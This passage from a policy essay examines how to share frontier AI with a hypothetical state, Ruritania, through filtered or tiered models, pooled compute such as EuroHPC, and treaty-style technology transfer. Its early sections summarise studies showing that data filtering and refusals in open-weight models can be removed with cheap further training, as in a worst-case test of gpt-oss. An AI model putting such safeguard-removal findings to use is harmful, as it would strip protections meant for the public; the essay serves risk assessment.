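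Tests of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, had already raised doubts about filtering. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, from animals to fungi. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that this only partly kept Evo 2 from modelling such viruses. Less than an hour of further training on one chip let it model the DNA of a virus it had not seen, provided the new training data included close relatives. It learned much less about distant relatives, and in one of two tests it learned nothing measurable. About 29 hours of training raised the correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. The new score was still weak but approached that of a model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Wei and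 colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the missing ability had returned. Maiwald and colleagues trained paired models that allow this comparison, and their results suggest that nearly all of the missing ability can return.

Developers may be able to make the missing knowledge harder to regain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also actively suppressed medical knowledge while pre-training a model with a billion weights. Regaining the knowledge took more than 20 times as much further training text as with filtering alone. But a starting cost of 50 dollars is so low that multiplying it by 20 gives only 1,000 dollars. This comparison is crude because the models and subjects differ.

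The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks filtering among the most durable defences available. That is fair compared with other safeguards, most of which fail almost at once. The framework also warns that researchers do not yet know which training material produces which ability, and that a filtered model can use dangerous information supplied later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did this when given a passage containing the answer. An extra safeguard helped, but no defence they tried held against an attack that combined supplied text with further training.

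### Testing the worst case before release

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion weights. At half a byte per weight, it needs about 60 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital could run it on a single advanced chip. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an attacker with skilled staff, strong training methods and at least a million dollars' worth of chip time.

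The researchers cut the model's refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. Training it for biology, with web browsing, raised its scores on many tests, but it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the company's biology tests, by one point. Training on 264 hacking puzzles barely improved its performance in cybersecurity. On simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints.

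OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified gpt-oss was also below "High". OpenAI was judging its own release, but external tests with the nonprofit SecureBio also found that the modified model performed at about o3's level in biology.

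The safeguards on gpt-oss failed completely. The model was limited because even expensive training could not make it capable enough. Filtering seems to have contributed little to this. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data, yet gpt-oss did as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. This is compatible with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything on their chosen subject, because a filter that lets half the material through may achieve very little.

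OpenAI also justified the release by showing that other open-weight models already did about as well on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this comparison is not enough on its own, because a series of releases that each add only a little could still bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. They expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach that level.

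### One model at two levels of restriction

Anthropic's Claude Fable, for the public, and Claude Mythos, for vetted customers, are the clearest current example of one model with two levels of safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company offered the public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

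Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters that send risky requests to a weaker model affected fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. The share varied widely between customers, because at launch Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. A scientist looking for a new antibiotic would have run into the limit constantly, though a Ruritanian tax official might never have noticed it.

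Anthropic has since narrowed the restrictions. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says the biology filters now interrupt harmless elementary and medical questions 85% less often, but life-science research still goes to weaker models. Fable 5.2, the current version, works the same way. Security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access through separate programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic can therefore lift the biology limits for a laboratory while keeping the limits on hacking.

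This arrangement works only because Anthropic keeps the weights. Giving Ruritania the weights of Fable would mean giving it Mythos, because Ruritania could run the model without the filters.

Offering a weaker model instead may not give lasting protection. Anthropic's scores show that Opus 5.5, a later model from the tier below Mythos, soon overtook Mythos 5.1 when tested without its safeguards.

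| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a simulated cyberattack | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that attach to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Sharing a weaker model, or sharing a model later, mainly delays access to dangerous abilities, and the delay helps only if people use it to prepare. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) call the period between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its general release the "embargo window". Software companies can use it to repair flaws. In biology, companies that make DNA to order might need to update how they screen customers' requests, and public laboratories might need to validate new diagnostic tests, which could take months. Trump and colleagues therefore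 propose ending an embargo when such work is complete rather than on a fixed date.

### Can a limited model offer independence without danger?

Supporters of limited models can argue that sharing them avoids the choice between Ruritania's independence and everyone else's safety. The project would hand over a model with the useful abilities but without the dangerous ones. If the dangerous abilities stayed out, and the useful ones were what Ruritania wanted, Ruritania would have a model that nobody could take away and that could do little serious harm.

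Separating useful capabilities from dangerous ones is easy for a model that reads X-rays. It may also be possible for Ruritania's most urgent problem, finding a new antibiotic. Antibiotics treat bacteria, so a protein model trained without data on viruses could still help. But the same model would be least useful in a viral epidemic, when Ruritania might need it most.

Cyber defence is much harder, because defenders and attackers both begin by looking for flaws. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic allows Fable to find flaws but not to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure writing exploits, but it was less clearly ahead at finding flaws. One start-up said that small open-weight models could recognise several of the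 flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. This evidence gives some support to Anthropic's limit, because it suggests that a model that only found flaws would add less to what attackers could already do.

A model that cannot write exploits is also less useful to defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Suppose such a model reports 200 possible flaws in Ruritania's tax software, of which 50 are real. If each report takes an engineer half a day to check, finding the real ones would take 100 working days. With a model that could write exploits, the engineers might start on repairs almost immediately.

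Attackers could also use Ruritania's model to find a flaw, then exploit it with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which has already turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Sharing a model that finds flaws but doesn't exploit them would be safer under a monopoly that kept such open-weight models out of circulation.

Whether the separation lasts long enough depends on who might try to undo it. A filter that someone with some expertise can reverse for 100 dollars may stop a careless student, but it will not stop a government or an organised thief. Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in restricting access to the data left out of training, because their models learned little about one family of viruses from data on the others. But most data on viral proteins is already public, so this would work better for data that laboratories have not yet published.

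Limits on a model's size and scope are the most likely to last after its weights are handed over, but they also remove the most value. For a general-purpose model near the frontier, no method tested so far prevents a determined recipient from adding or restoring a dangerous ability.

### A permanent second-best

States might find the limits on a shared model unacceptable even if those limits worked perfectly. The project would decide which abilities were too dangerous to share, and Ruritania could not check that decision without the full model. The project might come to withhold the most profitable abilities as well. Ruritania's laboratories would always have worse tools than their competitors, which would give its best scientists a reason to leave. The limits might cause more resentment than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has, because AI has many more uses than nuclear technology.

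Trump and colleagues, who write as scientists and do not represent any excluded state, share part of this worry. They warn that early access for a small circle of companies and national partners would start to look like a scientific hierarchy. They would choose trusted users by role and competence, including qualified institutions abroad and scientists in regions likely to suffer outbreaks. Anthropic has been more restrictive, at first giving access to Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, although it said it was working with the government to include foreign partners.

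The reply is that useful tools now are worth more than promises of better ones later. Suppose a limited model would be worth 7 units a month to Ruritania from today, while the project promises a full model worth 10 units a month starting in two years. Over five years, the limited model would be worth 7 × 60 = 420 and the full model 10 × 36 = 360, even if the project kept its promise. Over ten years, the full model would be worth more if the promise were kept, 960 against 840, but its expected value would be only 480 if the chance of that were even.

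This reply is convincing about medicine but much less so about rank, which a government may value for reasons that no monthly sum captures. It also treats the two offers as alternatives, but Ruritania could accept the limited model and keep pressing for the full one, unless the terms required it to stop asking or give up developing its own models. It should refuse such terms because they would make a temporary limit permanent.

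The project could also restrict only the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use knowledge out of a model and let only trusted users connect it to a separate library containing that knowledge. They had closed models in mind, but a project could give Ruritania the filtered weights outright and let its approved laboratories consult the library as a metered service. If the model were worth 9 a month without the library and 10 with it, Ruritania would lose (10 − 9) × 12 = 12 from a year's cutoff, compared with 41 in the first example of a cutoff. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) proposes a simpler division, with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. Ruritania's laboratories would then depend on the project for the entire fully capable model. With a library, they would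 depend on it only for the restricted knowledge, but the project would have to trust them not to copy what they read.

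## Sharing computing power

Ruritania needs chips to run any model, limited or not. Computing power, or compute, would give Ruritania more freedom than an account with the project, because it could choose which models to run or train. But compute would be less immediately useful, since Ruritania would still have to find a model and engineers.

Dennis and colleagues think compute is attractive to share partly because chips are easy to buy, donate or reassign. But chips age, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes Nvidia's H100, which many studies use as a yardstick, as approaching the end of its life. An old H100 that still works calculates as fast as a new one, but newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so a country that stops receiving them falls further behind each year.

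### Who can switch off the chips

Ruritania could get compute in four ways, which differ mainly in who controls the machines.

| Form | Who can stop it | How fast | What Ruritania keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns, in its own data centre | Nobody abroad, unless the chips need remote permission to run, but suppliers can refuse parts and replacements | Over years | Working chips, fewer each year |
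| Chips that a foreign firm owns and runs in Ruritania | The firm, or the firm's government | Within hours | The building, the power supply and machines it cannot log in to |
| Reserved time in a foreign cloud | The provider, or the provider's government | Within hours | Any data and models it has copied home |
| A share in a common pool | The host country, or the pool's governing body | Within hours if the host breaks the rules, otherwise after a formal decision | A legal claim, and perhaps part of the machines' value |

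Owning the chips protects Ruritania best. Its national question-answering service needed 2,800 chips in the earlier example. If suppliers stopped all deliveries and a tenth of the original chips failed each year, 1,960 would be left after three years, enough for 70% of demand in the busiest hour. Keeping 560 spare chips would delay the decline by two years. Ruritania would also miss software updates, but its chips could run each job without a new file from their maker, unlike an F-35, which needs one before a mission.

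Having chips in the country helps much less if a foreign firm owns them. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed what companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI sell to governments that want more independence, and found that the products can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often shift dependence rather than remove it. The firm's home government may also have legal power over the data, because the United States and China both have laws that can make their companies hand over data stored abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and argued that the two governments may have legal reach over a significant part of the world's data centres through the companies that run them. Ruritania could still cut off the electricity, as in the deals that trade data centres for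 model access.

Cloud time is the cheapest way to start, and it suits the provider's government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argued that the United States should want AI developers to keep renting from the cloud, because most providers are American and must follow American rules. Easy access would also make customers more reliant on American software and less inclined to develop their own. Reserving capacity protects Ruritania from being outbid when chips are scarce, but not from an order like the one in June.

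### Whose territory, whose company, whose chips

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) breaks "compute sovereignty" into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. The study covered nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training AI.

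Most countries therefore had no AI compute from these providers. The count leaves out government supercomputers and companies' private machines, so it missed chips in some of those countries. But it shows how few governments could rent AI chips from a large provider in their own country.

Europe's public supercomputers do well on the first two questions and badly on the third. They are in EU countries, and public bodies own most of them. In January 2026, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC AI Factories* (2026) listed 30,324 AI chips in operation, all from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and another 27,104 on the way from Nvidia. Making the chips does not by itself let a foreign company log in and turn the machines off. But the owners will need American suppliers again when the chips wear out.

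### A working pool

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is the best existing example of a common pool. Its governing board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). Under the regulation published on EUR-Lex, EuroHPC owns the largest supercomputers. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running them, and the host country or a group of countries pays the rest. After at least five years, the board may transfer a machine to its host for its remaining value, sell it or scrap it.

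A host that locked out its partners would face the EU's Court of Justice, which has jurisdiction over hosting agreements. That threat is credible among countries that already obey the court. A pool that Ruritania formed with distant neighbours would have no such court, so the country with the machines could keep them for itself. EuroHPC's rules allow only EU members to host machines, so a participating state outside the EU can help pay for one but cannot host it.

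The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a small amount of pooled compute is enough to make dependence reversible, even for states that cannot build everything themselves. In the formula for the cost of a cutoff, a pool raises *f* because members have somewhere to run a downloaded model when a foreign provider leaves. The pool helps only if it has spare capacity, which could run out if every member lost foreign access on the same day and needed the same chips.

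### What users of the pool receive

EuroHPC gives AI developers free access to its machines through 19 "AI Factories", which combine supercomputers with training and expert help, and 13 smaller "antennas". EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers small firms and start-ups up to 50,000 GPU-hours on one machine for up to three months, and promises approval within four working days. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the most common type of AI chip. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists a larger grant that lasts up to a year. Scientists who want an extremely large share of a machine go through a six-month review.

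Between December 2021 and January 2026, EuroHPC awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of roughly 62,000 each. A node is a computer that may hold several AI chips or none, so this total cannot be converted into GPU-hours. The total counts time awarded, and projects may have used less.

EuroHPC JU lists some poorer countries, including Armenia, Moldova and Tunisia, as eligible to apply for the EU's share of time on supercomputers acquired before 2020, the oldest machines in the pool. Dennis and colleagues mention proposals for regional compute "banks", but found that existing public schemes were mostly in rich countries. The United States created its National AI Research Resource for academic researchers, and Britain has been developing an AI Research Resource. India's IndiaAI Mission subsidises time on chips that private companies own. These national schemes would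 help Ruritania only if their governments opened them to foreigners.

### What 50,000 chip-hours can do

An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. One Fast Lane allotment, if the chips were H100s, would therefore provide

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 = 7.2 × 10^22 calculations

The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for two models and with the amount of training at which China's draft export rules would restrict a model. The last column uses JUPITER, a German machine that EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) rates as equal to about 24,000 H100s.

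| Training run | Calculations | H100-hours | Fast Lane allotments | Days using all of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 4 million | 81 | 7 |
| GPT-5 (speculative) | about 5.8 × 10^25 | 40 million | 810 | 70 |
| Threshold in China's draft | 10^26 | 69 million | 1,400 | 120 |

These figures cover only the final run, and developers also use a lot of compute for experiments. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the newest frontier models probably took more compute. Even so, Europe's strongest public machine could train a model on the scale of GPT-5 in about ten weeks if one team had all of it. Sharing the machines among hundreds of projects prevents this.

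A ministry's everyday needs are far smaller. Running 23 chips continuously for 90 days takes about 50,000 chip-hours. Suppose a Ruritanian ministry has 20,000 staff who each ask 20 questions a day and get 1,000-token answers. The ministry uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one advanced chip, and each chip produces 1,250 tokens a second, the rate assumed earlier for the national service.

- 20,000 × 20 × 1,000 = 400 million tokens a day
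- 400 million ÷ 28,800 seconds in a working day ≈ 13,900 tokens a second
- 13,900 × 2 for the busiest hour = 27,800 tokens a second
- 27,800 ÷ 1,250 ≈ 22.2, so the ministry needs 23 chips

One allotment would run the ministry's assistant for three months. It would also be more than enough to adapt a model to the Ruritanian language. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, so continuing to train a model with 30 billion weights on 10 billion tokens would use about a fortieth of the allotment. But the grant ends after three months, and a ministry can't redesign its work every quarter, so the length of a grant matters more to a public service than its size. A laboratory that wants to train a large model, by contrast, needs many chips at once.

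### Europe's planned gigafactories

In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists 18 member states that had agreed to jointly buy computing time at them. Four medium sites would start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100s each and grow to 75,000. Three large ones would start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000.

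At full size, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, 25 times as many as JUPITER. Their minimum power requirements total 930 megawatts, slightly less than the single gigawatt site in the earlier example of trading a data centre for access. Europe's largest public compute programme would therefore be modest compared with the private data centres that frontier developers are building.

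Private consortia would pay for the sites, which would cost an estimated 4 to 5 billion euros or more each. Public bodies would buy computing time on them over five years. The EU could pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states would have to contribute at least as much as the EU. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the EU has committed only 1 billion euros, and that another 4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

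The programme is already late. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that EuroHPC had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids was weak evidence that companies weren't interested, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. But on 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027, because member states needed more time to approve their own contributions.

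The tender strictly limits foreign control. A company or public body that Europeans effectively control must lead each site, staff in the EU must carry out critical operations, and foreign laws must not give outsiders access to the core systems. Bidders should also plan to have European software running within four years of opening. European chips are optional, and Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips will still come from America. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*.

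The sites also need paying customers. The tender lets large foreign cloud companies rent capacity and sell services from it, and exempts those services from the general sovereignty rules. Open Future objects that the companies big enough to make the sites profitable are likely to include those Europe wants to depend on less. EuroHPC argues that a site without early customers may never open. If American companies rented most of a site and an American order then made them leave, Europe would keep the machines but might struggle to pay for them.

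### Why the use of chips is hard to limit

A project that sells its model's answers can read the questions, but one that lends chips may see little more than how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. The same chips can be used to summarise patients' records or to train a model to find software flaws.

The chips a state needs for ordinary public services are also enough for serious training. Even if Ruritania's 2,800 chips were only as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^24 calculations, the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, in about ten days. They could match the final training run of Kimi K2.5 in about 60 days. To keep Ruritania below the limit by restricting the number of chips, a project would also have to deny it a national AI service.

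The most worrying misuse, undoing a model's safety filtering, may need very little compute. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that it takes ten chip-hours, so a single Fast Lane allotment would be enough to do it 5,000 times. But as long as anyone can rent a chip for ten hours, the allotment adds almost nothing to this danger. Large grants add more, because few people can otherwise obtain thousands of connected chips. If a monopoly controlled the chip supply, even small grants might give criminals compute they could not otherwise get.

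The amount of computing power required is a weaker reason for the project to refuse. Giving 2,800 chips to each of 100 countries of Ruritania's size would serve three billion people and take 280,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts each, they would draw 560 megawatts, or about 0.6% of the 100 gigawatts that AI data centres may use by 2030. Reasoning models and agents could need ten times as much computing power or more, which would make the gift noticeable but still manageable.

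### Conditions, and why recipients object to them

The provider could require users to identify themselves and report what they are doing. Know-your-customer rules, which banks already follow, would require cloud companies to check who is renting large amounts of compute. EuroHPC asks users of its AI Factories for a report when their time ends. Gigafactories would have to screen all users, including the customers of foreign cloud companies, and a public body would have to approve agreements with foreign users that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests or security.

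Such checks can keep out known criminals, but users can easily falsify reports they write themselves. Recipients can reasonably object that the provider would learn about their defence research and their companies' plans. "Strategic interests" is also broad enough that a provider could use it to refuse a Ruritanian firm merely for competing with one of the provider's own.

Limits on workloads would target large training runs directly. A cloud provider can cap how many chips one customer uses together. If it gives chips away, it could supply them in separate servers without the fast links that large training runs need. Each server could still run a model that answers questions, so the hospitals would lose little. Ruritania objects that such a limit protects the monopoly as well as the public, because a country cannot become a rival if it can never train a large model. The provider might also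 lower the cap later, and engineers may find ways to train over slower links.

The project could also share services built on the chips instead of the chips themselves. The EU's tender distinguishes three layers: direct use of the machines, managed tools for building and training models, and ready-made AI services that include models already installed. At first, public buyers would take half of their time at the medium sites, and 40% at the large ones, as ready-made services. These services suit offices without engineers and let the operator apply filters. For Ruritania, they would amount to metered access, since the operator would decide which models were available.

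Location checks are meant to stop recipients from passing chips on. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. The check can reveal smuggling to another continent, but it may not show which side of a nearby border the chip is on, and it cannot show what the chip is calculating.

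Recipients would have to let a foreign authority track where their government's computers are. If the chips also shut down when they fail a check, a damaged cable could shut down a hospital's computers, and the provider could do the same deliberately. A state that accepted this would legally own the chips but depend on the provider much as a cloud customer does.

The project could deliver chips in yearly batches instead of using a remote switch. If chips last five years, Ruritania needs 560 new ones a year to keep 2,800 running. If Ruritania broke the agreement, the project could stop the deliveries, and Ruritania would lose about a fifth of its capacity each year. That would give its hospitals time to find another supplier and the two governments time to settle the dispute. But a government that wanted to misuse the chips would also have several years to do so.

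## Promises to transfer know-how: the ozone and climate treaties compared

Chips wear out and models go out of date, so Ruritania might ask the project to teach it how to make its own. In both the ozone and climate treaties, rich countries promised, in very similar words, to pass cleaner technology to poorer ones. The ozone treaty came with a fund, deadlines and trade bans, and developing countries have given up most of the chemicals it covers. The climate treaties have led to much less deliberate transfer. But even the ozone treaty was better at helping countries use new technology than at helping them make it.

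### Equipment, licences and skill

Technology transfer means passing on the ability to make a thing rather than the thing itself. Treaty negotiators often use the term more loosely. A background paper for UN DESA, the United Nations' economic and social department, quotes a definition from the UN's climate science panel that covers flows of "know-how, experience and equipment".

Suppose Ruritania wants to make a new refrigerant, the fluid that carries heat out of a refrigerator. It needs equipment, such as reactors and pipes, and a licence if someone has patented the process. It also needs tacit skill, which is what experienced workers know but cannot fully write down, such as how to tell that a reaction is about to go wrong. Ruritania can have the equipment shipped and quickly sign a licence, but people usually learn tacit skill by working beside someone who already has it. UNCTAD, the UN's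 trade and development body, regards such skills and intangible know-how as a key part of any transfer, because without them the recipient may be unable to produce anything.

A trade secret also has no expiry date, unlike a patent. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, and anyone may use it once the patent expires. Much of what frontier AI developers know is secret, and a copy of a model's weights does not reveal the training method.

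Know-how reduces dependence mainly by shortening the time a country needs to replace a lost supply. In the first cutoff example, Ruritania needed twelve months and lost 41. If trained engineers halved that time to six months, it would lose (10 − 7) × 6 + 5 = 23. The project could not take back the engineers' knowledge, but the engineers might emigrate and their methods would become outdated.

### How the ozone treaty works

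Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. They damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to freeze and then halve their production and use of CFCs. In 1990 members agreed on dates for ending both, and amendments have added other chemicals to the treaty.

The provision in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5* let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. Ruritania, with thirty million people, would have qualified if it used less than 9,000 tonnes a year.

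Under the same article, developing countries' capacity to comply depends on whether they receive the promised money and technology. If a country has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because that help was inadequate, it may notify the treaty's secretariat. The other members must then decide at their next meeting what to do, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against the country before then. This gives recipients a formal way to respond to a broken promise, although the members as a whole decide the outcome.

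The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10A* requires each member to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best safe substitutes and related technologies reach developing countries quickly and "under fair and most favourable conditions". India had wanted transfer to be mandatory because private Western companies owned most of the technology. According to an opinion article in The Hindu, industrialised countries saw this demand as "environmental blackmail", in the words of the chief American negotiator, and it failed after China softened its position. Governments had promised to pass on the technology without requiring the companies that owned most of it to sell.

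The ozone treaty's members made a firmer promise about money. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10* created the Multilateral Fund, which is financed by rich members and must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. An incremental cost is what a country spends beyond what it would have spent without the treaty. The list of these costs that members adopted in 1990, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, includes new equipment, patents and royalties, retraining, and research to adapt a technology to local conditions. The Fund also takes savings into account.

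Suppose a Ruritanian refrigerator factory must spend 500,000 dollars on equipment, 100,000 on a licence and 50,000 on retraining. During an agreed transition period, it also pays an extra 120,000 for the new refrigerant and saves 70,000 on other materials. The incremental cost is 500,000 + 100,000 + 50,000 + 120,000 − 70,000 = 700,000 dollars. However, the Fund pays only costs that its executive committee has agreed to.

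Seven developing and seven other countries sit on that committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. With all fourteen voting, that means at least ten votes, with at least four from each group. Neither the donors nor the recipients can therefore decide how the donors' money is spent without support from the other group.

The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting those chemicals to them in 1993. Members later extended the bans to other substances and to products containing them. A country that had not joined could still trade normally if the members found it was obeying the controls.

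### Money spent and chemicals phased out

By 2025 the Multilateral Fund had paid out 3.9 billion of the 4.5 billion dollars it had approved, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, and 86% of them were complete. Developing countries have phased out CFCs and halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, and expect to eliminate a later group of chemicals, the HCFCs, by 2030. The Ozone Secretariat puts the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%.

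Some Indian makers of insecticide sprays abandoned CFCs before India joined the treaty, because another propellant was cheaper, so the Fund does not deserve all the credit. But few international promises of help have produced such a clear result for the money spent.

Donors still have to renew the promise every three years. For 2024 to 2026 they adopted a budget of 965 million dollars, the largest in the Multilateral Fund's history. In November 2026 they agreed on 695 million for the next three years, including 335 million carried over from earlier budgets. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the treaty's technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need 1.23 to 1.69 billion. The new budget covers 41% to 57% of that, but the Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate.

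### Using the substitutes and making them

*Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, by Jha and Hoffmann, collects case studies from the 1990s on who found the transition away from CFCs easy and who did not. Thailand made no CFCs, so it only needed to switch to substitutes. Its electronics factories cut their imports of CFC cleaning solvents by almost 95% within a few years. Alternatives were available at little extra cost, and many of the factories belonged to foreign companies that already had the new equipment.

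India made its own CFCs and wanted to make the substitutes too. Jayashree Watal's study of India, in the same collection, describes an Indian company's attempt to buy the technology for HFC-134a, the leading new refrigerant. A multinational supplier quoted $25 million. As alternatives, it offered a joint venture in which it would hold the majority, or a deal that restricted exports from India. The company rejected both. Indian industry thought the technology was worth at most $8 million, and only $2 million after the price of HFC-134a fell.

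The buyers made those valuations and had reason to aim low. A study for the World Bank had put a fair fee between 10 and 25 million. But the conditions are harder to explain as a disagreement over price. Indian producers believed the supplier was trying to avoid creating a competitor, which is a common reason for refusing to license technology.

The Fund did little to solve the problem. Although patents and royalties were on its list, it had no guidelines at the time for financing factories that would make substitutes. Donors would pay for India to develop its own process only if India promised never to ask for money to buy a foreign one in the same sector. Two Indian companies decided to pay a national laboratory themselves to develop the technology.

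South Korean firms complained of very high royalties, which some took as a polite refusal. The figures in the study of Korea cover all kinds of technology, not only ozone substitutes. Of 168 Japanese technologies that Korean firms acquired in 1994, only 7 came with a ban on use in export products. This count leaves out deals that failed because the terms were unacceptable, so it may understate how often sellers sought such bans.

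Korea, which had agreed not to rely on the Fund, spent 13.5 million dollars on its own six-year research programme. The programme led to two factories for intermediate substitutes and a design for an HFC-134a plant. Meanwhile, the price of imported HFC-134a fell from 15,000 dollars a tonne in 1992 to about 4,400 in 1996. Korea had learned to make substitutes just as they became cheap to buy, and according to the study, the programme had not yet proved economically worthwhile.

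Later evidence is more encouraging. In *Cooling India with Less Warming*, Chaturvedi, Deol and colleagues (2016) found that developing countries made more than half of the world's HFC-134a by 2012, with China far ahead. They attribute this largely to the expiry of the refrigerant's patent by 2005, and conclude that patents had not been a lasting obstacle to production in developing countries. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, so many patents expired before those countries had to switch. Stephen Andersen, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote a book with Sarma and Taddonio that assesses more than 1,000 technology transfer projects and draws lessons for climate policy.

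Watal and Chaturvedi et al. may both be right, because they studied different periods. An Indian company trying to make HFC-134a in 1996 could not get acceptable terms. Ten or fifteen years later, manufacturers in developing countries dominated the market, helped more by the passage of time than by the promise of fair conditions.

The dispute arose again over HFO-1234yf, a newer refrigerant for cars. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine that campaigns on the issue, complained that three companies controlled it and that it cost about 50 dollars more per kilogram than HFC-134a. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe another obstacle, the "application patent", which covers the use of a chemical in a particular kind of equipment. Because of such patents, an Indian firm could invent its own way of making a refrigerant and still be unable to sell it for use in cars. But the researchers also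 found some cooperation. One Indian manufacturer had agreed with the American company Honeywell to make HFO-1234yf under licence, and the Japanese company Daikin had let others use some of its patents on another refrigerant without charge.

### The climate treaties

The UN climate convention of 1992 uses similar language. Its Article 4.5 commits developed countries to take "all practicable steps to promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate" the transfer of clean technologies and know-how. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their own commitments depends on whether they receive money and technology, much as under the ozone treaty. But the convention set no dates for developing countries to stop using anything, so they had less to withhold if the help never came.

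At a 2010 conference in Cancún, governments set up a Technology Mechanism with two parts. A committee of experts studies policy and gives advice, while the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) responds to requests from developing countries. If one of these countries wanted to protect its coast from flooding, a government office would send the CTCN a request, and the CTCN would find specialists to carry out a study, draft a plan or train staff. The CTCN usually spends no more than 250,000 dollars on a request and does not buy factories or patents.

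The CTCN has had roughly 10 million dollars a year. If it spent all of that on requests of the maximum size, it could answer only 40 a year from about 150 developing countries. The ozone treaty's Fund has paid out about 110 million dollars a year on average for a much narrower problem. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most international climate finance goes through larger bodies such as the Green Climate Fund, some of whose projects also transfer technology. An independent review in 2017 found the CTCN's work relevant to countries' needs but its funding insecure.

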